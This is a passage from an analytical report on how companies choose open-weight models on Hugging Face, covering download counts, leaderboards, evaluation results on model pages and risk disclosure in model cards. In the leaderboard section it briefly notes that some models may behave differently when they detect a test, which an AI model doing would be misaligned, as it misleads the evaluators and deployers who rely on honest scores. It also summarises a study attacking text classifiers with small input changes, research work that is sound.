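Popular models did a little better when used as published. Even the highest correlation, 0.270, is weak, with the download ranking accounting for about 7% of the variation in the performance ranking. Likes predicted performance less well than downloads. After fine-tuning, the correlation was mostly slightly negative, except on hard items. Most of the engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed fine-tuned their models, and for people like them popularity would have been nearly useless for predicting the final result, at least on this task.

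The researchers also built a new test from 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in Asian countries, which four students labelled. Downloads again correlated weakly with performance, at 0.266. The models' average F1 was 0.41, while the scores reported by developers averaged 0.74. Some of that gap must come from the test, since the students often disagreed about the right label.

A model called german-sentiment-bert ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on the easy tweets. The model is for German and the tweets are in English, so people who downloaded it for German text may have chosen well. The same mismatch affects the whole comparison, because the 500 models include ones for Arabic, Japanese, Swedish, Russian and Indonesian. When they are tested on English without any fine-tuning, their scores reflect the language they were built for as well as their quality.

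The sample also consists mostly of models that almost nobody uses. The 100 most popular models had over 99.99% of all downloads among the 1,207, which leaves less than 0.01% for the other 400 in the study. The correlation therefore depends mostly on how those 400 are ordered, and a handful of downloads could move one of them up many places. It is weak evidence of whether the 5th most popular model is better than the 50th, which is closer to the choice a deployer faces.

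Kadasi and colleagues also found that 88% of the models with a reported score did worse when retested, but this doesn't establish their claim that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance. The figure excludes the roughly 60% of models that had no reported score. For the others, the researchers usually didn't know which data the developer had used, so they tested the models on their own datasets. Models generally do worse on unfamiliar data, so even an honestly reported score would often be higher than the researchers' result. The comparison does show that a deployer shouldn't expect a model card's score to hold for a different kind of text. Nine of the 12 engineers in the earlier interviews had noticed something similar.

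In the last part of the study, four people each checked all 500 model cards for 39 items and marked the information on each item as complete, partial or absent. They found nothing on bias, risks and limitations for 96% of the models, and nothing on uses to avoid for 99%. Most of the 500 models had hardly any users, so these percentages probably overstate how often deployers lack this information. The roughly 20 models with some information on risks could all be among the popular ones.

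Sentiment models with more complete cards tended to have more downloads, with a correlation of 0.619. Chae and colleagues found no such link among 500 popular models, but this doesn't contradict the result, since the sentiment models ranged from very popular to almost unused. Completeness also covers much more than safety. Kadasi and colleagues stress that the correlation could arise because good cards attract users or because developers with many users put more work into their cards. Completeness was only weakly correlated with performance, at 0.231 on the easy tweets.

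Accuracy is also only part of what a deployer needs to know. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked 20 text classifiers from Hugging Face by making small changes to the input, such as swapping a word or inserting a character. On average, 52.7% of the attacks made the model give a wrong answer. Many people were downloading models like these, but evidently that had not led anyone to fix the weakness, so a large number of downloads clearly doesn't mean that a model withstands such attacks. The study was not designed to compare popular models with obscure ones, so popular models might still be more robust than the rest.

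### Price, adaptation and hardware

Popularity may matter little to companies with a budget to meet. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the findings of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen concluded that companies were adopting these models because of their cost, the freedom to customise them, and performance close to that of the best American systems.

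According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb could have downloaded each model only once, so all this use might add no more to Hugging Face's download count than a student trying out the model at home.

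DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If that is right, a warning after deployment could still lead DoorDash to switch models if somebody there sees it.

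Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a business that used Cursor had no reason to look up Moonshot's documentation, however good it was.

The chairmen were arguing for the United States to develop cheaper open models of its own and to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that accompanied the findings, says part of the inquiry was about whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and "cheap, capable China-based alternatives", so price was part of the question from the start. Three companies are also a small sample, and a company under investigation by Congress has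 good reason to describe its choices as ordinary business decisions.

But other people in the industry give similar reasons. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said the use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost.

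None of these people put safety among their reasons for choosing a model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That is an opinion about companies in general, and the committees' investigation partly contradicts it. The committees reviewed internal evaluation records, so at least some testing took place. It is less clear whether anyone tested for harm to users as well as for quality.

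Hardware also limits which models people can choose. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so half of all downloads in 2025 were of models small enough for an ordinary laptop. The researchers infer that a few users have powerful machines while most do not. But automated tests also tend to download small models, so the median may understate the size of model that deployers can run.

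Much of this evidence is about choosing a cheap open-weight model over an expensive closed one. A company that has made that choice still has to pick from thousands of open-weight models, many of which are free to download and cost about the same to run. Popularity could matter a good deal in that second choice, even for a buyer who cares mostly about money.

### Does a high rank bring more users?

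Kadasi and colleagues suspect that models with many downloads attract even more because people notice them. The interviews lend this some support, because engineers said they use popularity to choose models. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and none of these researchers tested the idea directly. A direct test would require showing some users the real counts and others altered counts or none, then comparing which models each group deploys.

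Without such an experiment, a high rank can have many explanations. A model may collect downloads because it is good, because it fits on a cheap computer, or because a software library uses it in its tests. Any of these would raise its rank even if nobody looked at the rankings.

Airbnb, one of the companies in the House investigation, chose Qwen, the most-downloaded family of language models. It may have done so because Qwen was popular, but Qwen is also cheap to run, easy to adapt and available in many sizes, so Airbnb could well have made the same choice without seeing a download count. Anysphere, another company in the investigation, can't have chosen its model for its download rank, because it built its main product on a model from Moonshot, which Lambert and Brand place among the developers that are far from leading on downloads.

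Anysphere and DoorDash have engineers who can evaluate models themselves. A small team without the time or skill to do so has more reason to rely on a model's popularity, and is also less likely to notice when its downloads come largely from test machines.

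## Whether evaluation results reach the person choosing

A team that can't test models itself may look for a ranking by quality instead of popularity, such as a leaderboard. The people who run a leaderboard give many models the same test, or ask the public to compare the models' answers, and then list the models by score. A leaderboard could help people choose safer models, much as hygiene grades help them choose cleaner restaurants, but only if they look at it and the score covers safety.

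### Who uses leaderboards

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruiting them through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. Five were doctoral students, two were postdocs and one was a master's student. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that language models come from. The others worked on human–computer interaction, systems and privacy, or interdisciplinary subjects. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered how the person had last chosen a model and what they thought of public rankings.

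Five of the eight, including both systems and privacy researchers, had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and others they trusted, and one put the share at "90% of my usage". They trusted their peers most, independent testers next and developers least. Most also tried models on their own tasks, and once they found one good enough, they tended to keep using it.

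The paradox in the paper's title is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. This seems overstated, because people who had barely heard of leaderboards can't have relied on them much, and the researchers counted only three participants who used rankings to narrow their options. One participant called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven knew that developers can tune a model to do well on a fixed test. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, but the interviewer had shown them examples of both, so some were probably judging a kind of ranking they had just seen for the first time.

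Eight academics also poorly represent companies that put models into products. But like the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed, they didn't treat a public number as conclusive.

Seven of Sadeghi's participants wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to run, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. Some asked for failure and hallucination rates, and the systems and privacy researchers wanted tests of how well a model resists attack. Some also found the existing scores hard to interpret. One did not understand "what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%", referring to a well-known multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

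Download figures also suggest that many users aren't following the rankings. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face on 30 September 2025. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, came first with 11.6 million downloads, though no current quality ranking would put it near the top. But automated tests probably account for many of those downloads, as they do for OPT-125M, which came second.

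### What the rankings measure

For open-weight models, the best-known ranking used to be Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave every model the same questions in the same order. Sayed and Schuldt name four of its early tests: ARC, which uses school science questions; MMLU; HellaSwag, which asks the model to pick the most sensible ending to a passage; and TruthfulQA, which checks whether the model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA was the closest to a safety test. Hugging Face averaged the results, so a high score on ARC could offset a low one on TruthfulQA.

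As models improved, the tests became too easy to distinguish between them. In 2024 Hugging Face switched to six harder tests, which did not include TruthfulQA. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, saying that the tests were becoming obsolete and might lead developers to improve the wrong things.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks open and closed models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, picks the better one and then learns which models they were. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of the votes between them equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points gives 64%, but a lead of 10 points gives only 51%, so voters can rate models several places apart almost equally. Sadeghi and colleagues cite research in which removing a tiny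 fraction of the votes changed which model came first.

This rating includes no separate safety score. Voters may mark down refusals as well as dangerous answers, and someone who asks a medical question often can't tell that a confident answer is wrong.

Stanford's HELM is a family of leaderboards, including one for safety. Sayed and Schuldt describe this leaderboard, HELM Safety, as covering risks such as violence, fraud, discrimination and harassment. Another, MedHELM, covers 121 clinical tasks. A hospital supplier who opened only MedHELM would miss the general safety results. The Stanford team chooses which models to test, mostly leading ones from large developers, so a small company's fine-tuned model is unlikely to appear on either leaderboard.

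The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard accepts submissions from anyone. It ranks models by the share of medical exam questions and questions about research papers that they answer correctly. This helps someone choosing a model find one with broad medical knowledge, but it doesn't measure how reliably a model's answers direct a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

A general ranking would need more than one extra column to cover safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models, using a method from exam design that estimates each question's properties, such as its difficulty, as well as each candidate's ability. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Two models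 with the same overall safety score could therefore suit very different products. For example, a strict model might be right for a children's homework helper but useless to a company that analyses malicious software.

Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving safety out. For several of the benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten well-chosen questions per model to estimate the full score, cutting the cost by 97–99%. A harder problem is that some models may behave differently when they detect a test. The method caught simple cases of this, but a model that hid its behaviour better could still get a misleading score.

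### Private tests and public ranks

Developers can also improve their rank by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) criticised LMArena for letting some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also found that developers of closed models received far more of the site's vote and prompt data than developers of open-weight models, which helped them tune their models to voters' preferences.

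Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points (the standard deviation). The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points above the true rating on average. A competitor that submits only one version of an equally good model gets no such boost.

LMArena's operators said the paper contained errors. They also argued that developers who submitted fewer models were not treated unfairly, because any developer could submit more. That answers the complaint about access better than the one about selection, because readers of the leaderboard still can't see how many versions a developer tested to get its rank. Collecting new votes after release would remove the part of the boost that comes from luck, but not any advantage from choosing the version that voters like, which may be no better at a deployer's task.

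Sadeghi and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Meta submitted for ranking was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that differed substantially from the version it released to the public. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank therefore got a different model from the one that was ranked. The mismatch between the benchmark table and the loading commands for Gemma 4 31B creates a similar risk.

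### Scores on the model page

Evaluation results on the model's own page might reach more people, since a deployer may go there anyway for the licence or the loading instructions. For years the structured way to add them was a block called `model-index`, among the fields at the top of the model card. Each entry names a task, a dataset, a metric and a score. According to a comment in a GitHub issue about Hugging Face's documentation, the format came from Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to software and results.

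The uploader normally fills in this block. Hugging Face acknowledges that scores in model cards often come from the author, whereas leaderboard scores usually don't. Kadasi and colleagues' retests showed how poorly such scores can hold up on other data.

In February 2026 Hugging Face added a second system, announced in *Community Evals* (2026). The company complained that papers, model cards and testing sites reported different scores for the same model, leaving no single source to rely on. Each score now goes into a file in the model's `.eval_results` folder and appears on the model's page. Each benchmark's page gathers the scores of all models into a leaderboard. Hugging Face replaced its one general ranking with a separate ranking for each benchmark, built from results that other people supply.

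According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a results file must identify the benchmark and task and give a score. The date, a link to the source and notes on how the test was run are optional. Anyone with an account can submit a score for any model by opening a pull request (a proposal to change the files in a repository). The score appears on the model's page at once with a "community" label, so outside testers can show visitors a result without the developer's permission.

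For a "verified" label, the tester has to run the evaluation on Hugging Face's computing service using Inspect, an open-source testing program, and the file must include a valid code from that run. The label is good evidence that the test took place and produced the stated score, but it doesn't mean that the test suits the deployer's product or that Hugging Face considers the model safe. A "source" label is weaker because it requires only a link to logs or some other page.

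"Verified" has a different meaning on the evaluation results site run by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions who want to improve how people report AI tests. In *Get a verified checkmark*, the coalition offers a tick to any organisation that submits data through its official Hugging Face account. The tick confirms who submitted the results, so a developer can earn it for results that nobody else has checked. Someone who uses both sites could easily confuse the two labels.

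According to Hugging Face's documentation, developers who dispute a community score can remove it from the model's page by closing the pull request. They need this power because anyone could post a wrong or malicious number, but it also lets them remove an accurate score that makes the model look unsafe. The hub keeps a history of such changes, so a reader could still find the score, but most visitors have no reason to search through closed pull requests.

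The new system also affects what a download includes. The old results block is part of the model card, so anyone who downloads the card gets the results. The new files are separate, so an engineer who downloads only weights, configuration and Markdown files won't get them. A community score that the developer hasn't accepted appears on the website but isn't in the main version of the repository, so even someone who copies that whole version will miss it.

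### Getting the same score twice

A score is more useful if others can run the test and get the same result. Testers have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The group attributes gaps like this to differences in settings. One setting, temperature, controls how random the model's answers are. Another limits their length, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing its reasoning may miss a question it could have answered.

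Testers hardly ever publish all the basic settings they used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The length limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark. The developers gave none of the basic settings in these cases, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

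The benchmarks came with little explanation. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 pieces of information about each one, such as what it is meant to measure and its known limits. The typical benchmark provided about three of them (10.7%).

Deployers can seldom compare sources either, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. These cases may not be typical, since people are more likely to retest famous models and surprising results. The threshold also ignores chance variation, so some of the gaps may mean little. Even so, deployers have good reason to treat a single score on a page as approximate.

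EvalEval's remedy is a common format called Every Eval Ever, which records who ran a test, how they accessed the model and what settings they used. A conversion tool turns these records into the small files that Hugging Face needs, each with a link to the full record. Before submitting a score, the tool checks the model's page for an existing score on the same test and flags any conflict. A person must also approve the submission. Visitors to the page can then see the score and follow the link to find out how the tester got it.

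Those full records also feed a website for evaluation cards, which by default explains gaps in plain language. If the settings are missing, for example, readers see that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Some of them liked the site, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. The researchers have not yet tested whether it changes which model people choose.

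The UK government's AI Security Institute created Inspect, the program behind Hugging Face's "verified" label, and Hugging Face based its format for describing benchmarks on Inspect's. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026), published in September, describes the institute's work with EvalEval. Reproducible results help a deployer who is worried about harm only if the benchmark tests for harm.

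### How many results concern safety

EvalEval's collection has grown to about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. Hugging Face hosts over 2 million models, so the collection covers at most about 1% of them. The actual share is smaller because the collection includes closed models that nobody can download. Developers can also add scores to their model pages without going through EvalEval, so the collection's size doesn't show how many pages display structured results. But because downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, 22,000 well-chosen ones could cover most of what people use.

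A bigger limitation is that EvalEval's conversion tool handles only four benchmarks, none of which measures safety: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (a very difficult academic test) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The collection covers about 2,200 benchmarks, but if it has a record of how often a model helps with fraud, for example, the tool can't send that record to the model's page.

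Hugging Face has been adding benchmarks to its approved list. One of them is Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, another test of ability. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) reports the results of testing six open models on it in November. A safety benchmark could be added too, if its maintainers put it on the hub in the right format and asked Hugging Face to approve it.

Safety results exist elsewhere, mostly from outsiders. In Reuel and colleagues' data, the developer was the only source of results for 0.8% of the pairings of a model with a safety benchmark, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. This may be encouraging, because independent testers have less reason to make a model look good, but it could also mean that developers rarely publish scores on standard safety tests. For most of these results to appear on a model's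 page, somebody other than the developer would have to submit them, and the developer could then remove them.

### A government finding and the model page

The AI Security Institute recently tested leading models on cyber tasks, including two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found these open-weight models about as capable as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

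A company that offers the public a coding assistant built on one of these models might want to monitor for misuse more closely, since customers could use it to attack other people's systems. The finding covers only what the models can do, and the company would also need to know how easily they agree to do it.

Hugging Face's structured results are poorly suited to this finding because they require a score on an approved benchmark, and the institute reported a gap in months between groups of models. The institute could submit a separate score for each model if it registered its tests on the hub. It might not want to publish test questions about hacking, but keeping them private need not prevent registration, since the engineering exam that Rogge used is also private.

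Z.ai and DeepSeek could describe the finding in their model cards, but the hub doesn't require them to, and a developer has little commercial reason to advertise that its model is good at hacking. Anyone else could start a discussion on the model's page, as a user did for GLM-5.3, but the finding would appear among questions about bugs and memory use.

Deployers may be more likely to hear about such risks from the news. CBS News warned the public in the headline of an October 2026 story, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In *Scientific American*, Hall linked the popularity of Chinese open-weight models to the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer (*China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). Such coverage can make a company more careful about open-weight models in general, but a team that has already decided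 to use one still has to find out which models on its shortlist are riskier.

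## What model cards say about risks, and whether popular models say more

A team that finds no safety scores for the models on its shortlist can still read their model cards. A heavily used model will almost certainly have a card, but the card may not mention risks. Since 2022, researchers' estimates of the share of Hugging Face models with some risk or safety information have ranged from about 10% to 75%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers looked at different models and counted different things.

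### Sections, words and copied text

The oldest of these counts, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now useful mainly as a baseline. It covers the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those with cards received 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. They found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time, while the share with a training section was growing.

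The environmental impact section was the rarest, appearing in 639 cards (2.0%). In 84.8% of these, the text came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and draft part of its card. Software can estimate carbon emissions from the hardware and the running time. A list of the model's failures would be harder to automate, because somebody first has to test the model for them.

A keyword search can miss a section with an unusual name. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names. So counts like the one from 2022 are probably a little low.

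Mamirov and colleagues also rated how fully the 100 cards covered 11 topics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, but often only superficially. More than 90% covered the model's architecture. With 100 cards, the 65% figure could be off by nine percentage points in either direction even if the sample was random, but safety information would still be less common than technical information.

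Chae and colleagues got a higher figure for the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. They searched the models' documentation for words from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to the risks of generative AI, and found at least one in 376 cases (75.2%). The paper's summary table describes these models as having "safety-specific fields", which is misleading, since one matching word anywhere in the text was enough.

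Many of the words on these lists are ordinary. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word that begins with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that praised a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count under both headings. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 models. Harmful bias came next with 183. That count may be more accurate, although "bias" is also the technical name for some of the numbers inside a neural network.

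The 75.2% is therefore a generous estimate. The remaining 24.8% is more informative, because the lists are so broad that only a very sparse text would contain none of their words. The documentation for 124 of the 500 most-downloaded models apparently contained none, not even "harm", "privacy" or "security".

Even genuine risk text can repeat other cards and give readers nothing new. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% of them, about 64,000, reported risks. In 96% of these, the risk text was identical to the text in a set of 2,672 cards. Hugging Face thus had roughly one distinct account of risks for every 170 cards.

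Someone who uploads a compressed version of a model has good reason to copy the original's warnings, which still help the reader. But copied text can't include anything the uploader learned about the new version. Copying also makes the 14% a poor guide to how many people have thought about what their model might do wrong.

### What machine-readable records contain

A company that uses fifty models is unlikely to reread fifty cards regularly. For each model, it could instead keep an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the model's origin, data, licence and documented limits. Software companies already keep similar inventories of the components in their programs to help them find which products are affected when a component is faulty.

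Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of this information a program could collect from the hub. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2,942,466 public models. They ran a free generator on each one from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. The generator reads a model's card, metadata and configuration, and puts what it finds into a standard set of fields.

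The field for technical limitations had content in 16.7% of the records, and the field for a safety risk assessment in 9.8%. The description field had content in 99.99%, but nearly all of it was placeholder text, which a company would have missed if it checked its inventory only for empty fields. Only 211 records, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description.

The generator also gives each record a completeness score out of 100. The average was 54, but most of those points came from parts that are easy to fill. The category averages add up to about 57 points before penalties for missing fields, and around 44 of these come from the file format, basic metadata, and details such as the model's name, version and licence. The model-card category, which includes limitations and safety risks, contributed less than 6 points out of a possible 30. No record scored below 46.6, so a model could have no risk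 information and still appear about half documented.

Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records. The generator probably failed to recognise the text or to put it in the right field. It isn't credible that no developer had written about any of these topics, since Liang and colleagues had found a training section in nearly three-quarters of cards almost four years earlier.

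Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 records by hand, but against the generator's score reports, not the original model cards, so the check could catch errors in their own data processing but not passages the generator had missed. The figures for limitations and safety risks may therefore be too low, though the generator evidently found some text on these topics.

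A deployer who relies on the inventory is affected in much the same way whoever is at fault. Even if a developer has written that a model is unfit for medical advice, the company's records can still have nothing under intended use. Safety information can therefore also be lost when a model card is converted into an AIBOM record, although an AIBOM is meant to preserve it.

The table compares the main counts.

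| Source | Models | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 with cards, July 2024 | Text on risks | 14% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 with cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | At least one safety-related word | 75.2% |
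| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Content in the limitations field | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | The same | Content in the safety risk field | 9.8% |

A card whose only relevant sentence is "The model has strong coding capabilities but may produce harmful text" would pass the word search. A reader rating it by hand would probably call it superficial, a search for a limitations section would probably find nothing, and a generator might or might not pick it up. The same card could count as documented in one row of the table and undocumented in another.

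The results also depend on which models are counted. Kadasi and colleagues found that 96% of 500 sentiment models had no information on bias and risks. That disclosure rate is at the low end partly because most of those models had hardly any users. Heavily used models give a better idea of what a typical deployer will find, but the largest recent count of them also has the loosest definition of safety information.

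### Disclaimers and usable warnings

These counts don't show whether a deployer could act on the text. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short card for a language model, reworded to keep its developer anonymous. The card's limitations section begins, "As with all large language models, this system may exhibit biases", then lists demographic factors, professional fields and cultural contexts. A company building a recruitment tool could have guessed all of this. The developer doesn't say which groups the model treats differently, in which tasks, or whether anybody checked.

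A usable warning names a condition and what happens when it arises. Liang and colleagues quote a warning that a summarisation model may leave out information from the end of any input longer than 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words of English. A company that wants to summarise contracts can test this in a few minutes with a long contract, then split its documents into shorter pieces or choose a model that accepts longer inputs.

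The recruitment company would need similar information about bias. For instance, the developer could report that the model sometimes ranked a CV differently when only the applicant's name changed, and give the number of pairs tested and how often the ranking changed. The company could repeat that test on its own job adverts and decide whether the result was acceptable.

Many warnings are only partly useful. The developer of a biomedical model in the 2022 data noted that it might perform worse in other fields because most of its training text came from biomedicine. This gives a deployer in another field a good reason to test the model, but doesn't indicate how much worse it might perform. Some disclaimers are useful even without a test result. A hospital supplier who reads "Should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" learns that the developer doesn't support that use. Such statements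 were uncommon, as only 8.1% of the cards with a section on uses described misuse or unsuitable uses there.

Some evidence suggests that people choose more carefully when they see better risk information. Rao and colleagues built a program that drafts a risk report for a model. It searches the 2,672 cards with distinct risk text, along with 649 real incidents from a public database, for risks that seem relevant. It then arranges them by use and suggests ways to reduce them.

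In a first trial, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring application, and 74% preferred the program's report to an ordinary model card for this task. The researchers then asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for work in the media industry. With the program's reports, participants justified their choices better and decided more cautiously.

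However, the participants were given the documents and told to make a choice, so the trials can't show whether a busy engineer would open the report at all. The program assembles warnings from what people have already written about other models and past incidents, which helps a developer who doesn't know where to start. But it doesn't run the model, so it can't detect problems specific to that model, such as dropping the end of a long contract.

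### Why developers leave risks out

For an experiment in 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for models that lacked them, spending about 40 minutes on each. That didn't include testing the models for new failures, which can take far longer, but it was evidently enough time to write down what was already known. Something other than writing time must explain why so many risk sections are short or missing.

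Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most had fine-tuned existing models, and some had trained large models from scratch. They worked at companies, at universities or on their own. Each interview lasted 30 to 65 minutes.

Several developers doubted that anyone read the risk section. One had documented ethical considerations at length and never received a comment on the part about bias and limitations. Another's team had removed content from its training data at the owners' request and hired or organised people to attack the model in search of weaknesses. He said users thought the resulting section was good but "don't find it necessary". A third said users of his model skipped the documentation and asked him questions on the chat service Discord.

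A lack of feedback is weak evidence that nobody reads a card's warnings, because an engineer who learns from a card that a model is unsuitable will choose another and has no reason to thank the developer. But developers can't see those readers, so they have little evidence that the time they spend on cards is worthwhile. Some developers were also reluctant to read cards. One active contributor to Hugging Face complained of having to read "a very long page" and preferred a short description followed by experiments with the model. Contributors like him also choose other developers' models, which is a further reason to doubt that technical skill makes someone a patient reader of cards.

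Developers also tended to report what was easy to measure. One had tested his model, which handles images and text, on FairFace, a standard test for bias by gender, race and age. The test was simple to run, and other developers had published results he could compare with his own. He reported nothing on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because he rarely saw companies test for them. Another developer said he would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable" factor to document, and called toxicity and bias "way too hard".

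Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have ways to measure toxicity and bias across cultures, so the difficulty was partly a matter of perception. A warning doesn't always need a benchmark. The developer of the summarising model needed only to know how much text it could accept. Someone who had watched a model invent references could describe the prompt and the result without claiming to know how often it happened. Hugging Face's emphasis on comparable scores may make such reports seem less respectable than they are.

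Commercial interests also discourage developers from disclosing risks. The developer who wanted to document the easiest factor asked why anyone "would want to share their weaknesses" when they could praise the model's potential. Another, at a start-up, admitted limiting what he reported about bias. Some developers kept descriptions of their training data vague because it included copyrighted material and they feared legal trouble. A better template wouldn't help much in such cases, because the developers already know what to write and have decided to leave it out.

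It is also hard to say who should describe a model's risks when several people have worked on it. Those who fine-tuned the model could argue that its biases came from the base model, so the original developer should describe them. The original developer could reply that the risks depend on the product, which only the deployer knows. Both arguments have some merit, and together they can leave the deployer with no description of the risks.

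Some teams documented risks better because one member cared about them. On one team, a member who worked on climate impact made sure it systematically documented the model's environmental effects. The same team had recruited people to work on languages with little training data. It recorded which language families the model still covered poorly, which is useful to a company that serves speakers of those languages.

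The interviews covered only people in the United States and the European Union, because of restrictions on the research. They can't explain the habits of Alibaba, Z.ai or other Chinese developers, who now produce many of the models that deployers download.

### Do popular models say more?

Popular models tend to have fuller cards. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used October 2023 data on the 15,000 most popular models, which accounted for about 99% of downloads. They compared the top 1,000 with the bottom 1,000. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to check each card for a description, limitations, instructions for use, training details and evaluation results. Half of a model's documentation score came from this check and half from the amount of available metadata.

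The top 1,000 scored significantly higher, whether the researchers measured popularity by downloads or by the number of software projects that used a model. But limitations were one of five items in half of the score, so a model could score 90 out of 100 without any mention of them. The result therefore supports the claim that popular models have better documentation in general, but it is much weaker evidence that their documentation covers risks better.

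A newer, larger comparison has a similar weakness. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) began with the 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Excluding models less than about six months old, repositories smaller than 300 MiB and models with fewer than two likes left 66,909. The study then compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80%, omitting the middle 10% to make the contrast clearer.

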